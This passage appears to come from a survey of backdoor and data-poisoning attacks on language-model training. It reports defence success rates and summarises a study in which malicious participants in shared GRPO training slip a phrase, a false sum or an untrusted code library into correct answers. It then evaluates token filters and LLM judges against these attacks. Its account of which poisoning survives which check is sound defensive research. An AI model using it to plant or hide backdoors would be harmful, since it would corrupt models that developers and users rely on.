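Four defences applied after training had little effect, reducing attack success on Qwen2.5-3B from 68.9% to between 56.5% and 61.5%. Two of them, CleanGen and CROW, were much more effective against a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning with the same number of examples, reducing its success from 78.8% to 28.5% and 23.5% respectively.

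Checking the prompts looks more promising, although Guo and colleagues didn't test it. They acknowledge that their trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to detect. Harmful requests would also stand out in a mathematics dataset, but not in preference data for safety training, which is supposed to contain them.

Correct answers can also carry unwanted content in shared training. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied GRPO training in which several computers exchange responses and a quarter of the participants are malicious. The malicious responses reached the right answer but included an irrelevant phrase, a false sum, an untrusted code library or needless length. Within 40 rounds, honest participants' models were using the phrase in nearly 100% of their responses. Most of these behaviours need no trigger, but the results show what checking responses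 can catch when the rewards are correct.

One defence rejects a response if any of its tokens (words or parts of words) is not among the 50 that the shared model ranks as most likely at that point. It stopped the phrase and the code library, but not the false sum or the long responses. Another defence uses a separate language model to judge each response.

| Judge | Accepted responses with the phrase | Accepted responses with the false sum | Accepted honest responses |
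|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, reasoning first | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| Qwen 14B, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning first | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most poisoned responses also rejected a quarter of the honest ones. No judge stopped the long responses. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit for these.

They also describe an exact check but did not build it. If every participant runs the same model with reproducible arithmetic and publishes its random seed, anyone can regenerate a response and reject it if a single word differs. This is the language-model version of replaying an action log. It would catch responses that an attacker wrote or edited, but not poisoned prompts or reversed preference labels, because in those cases the model did generate the responses.
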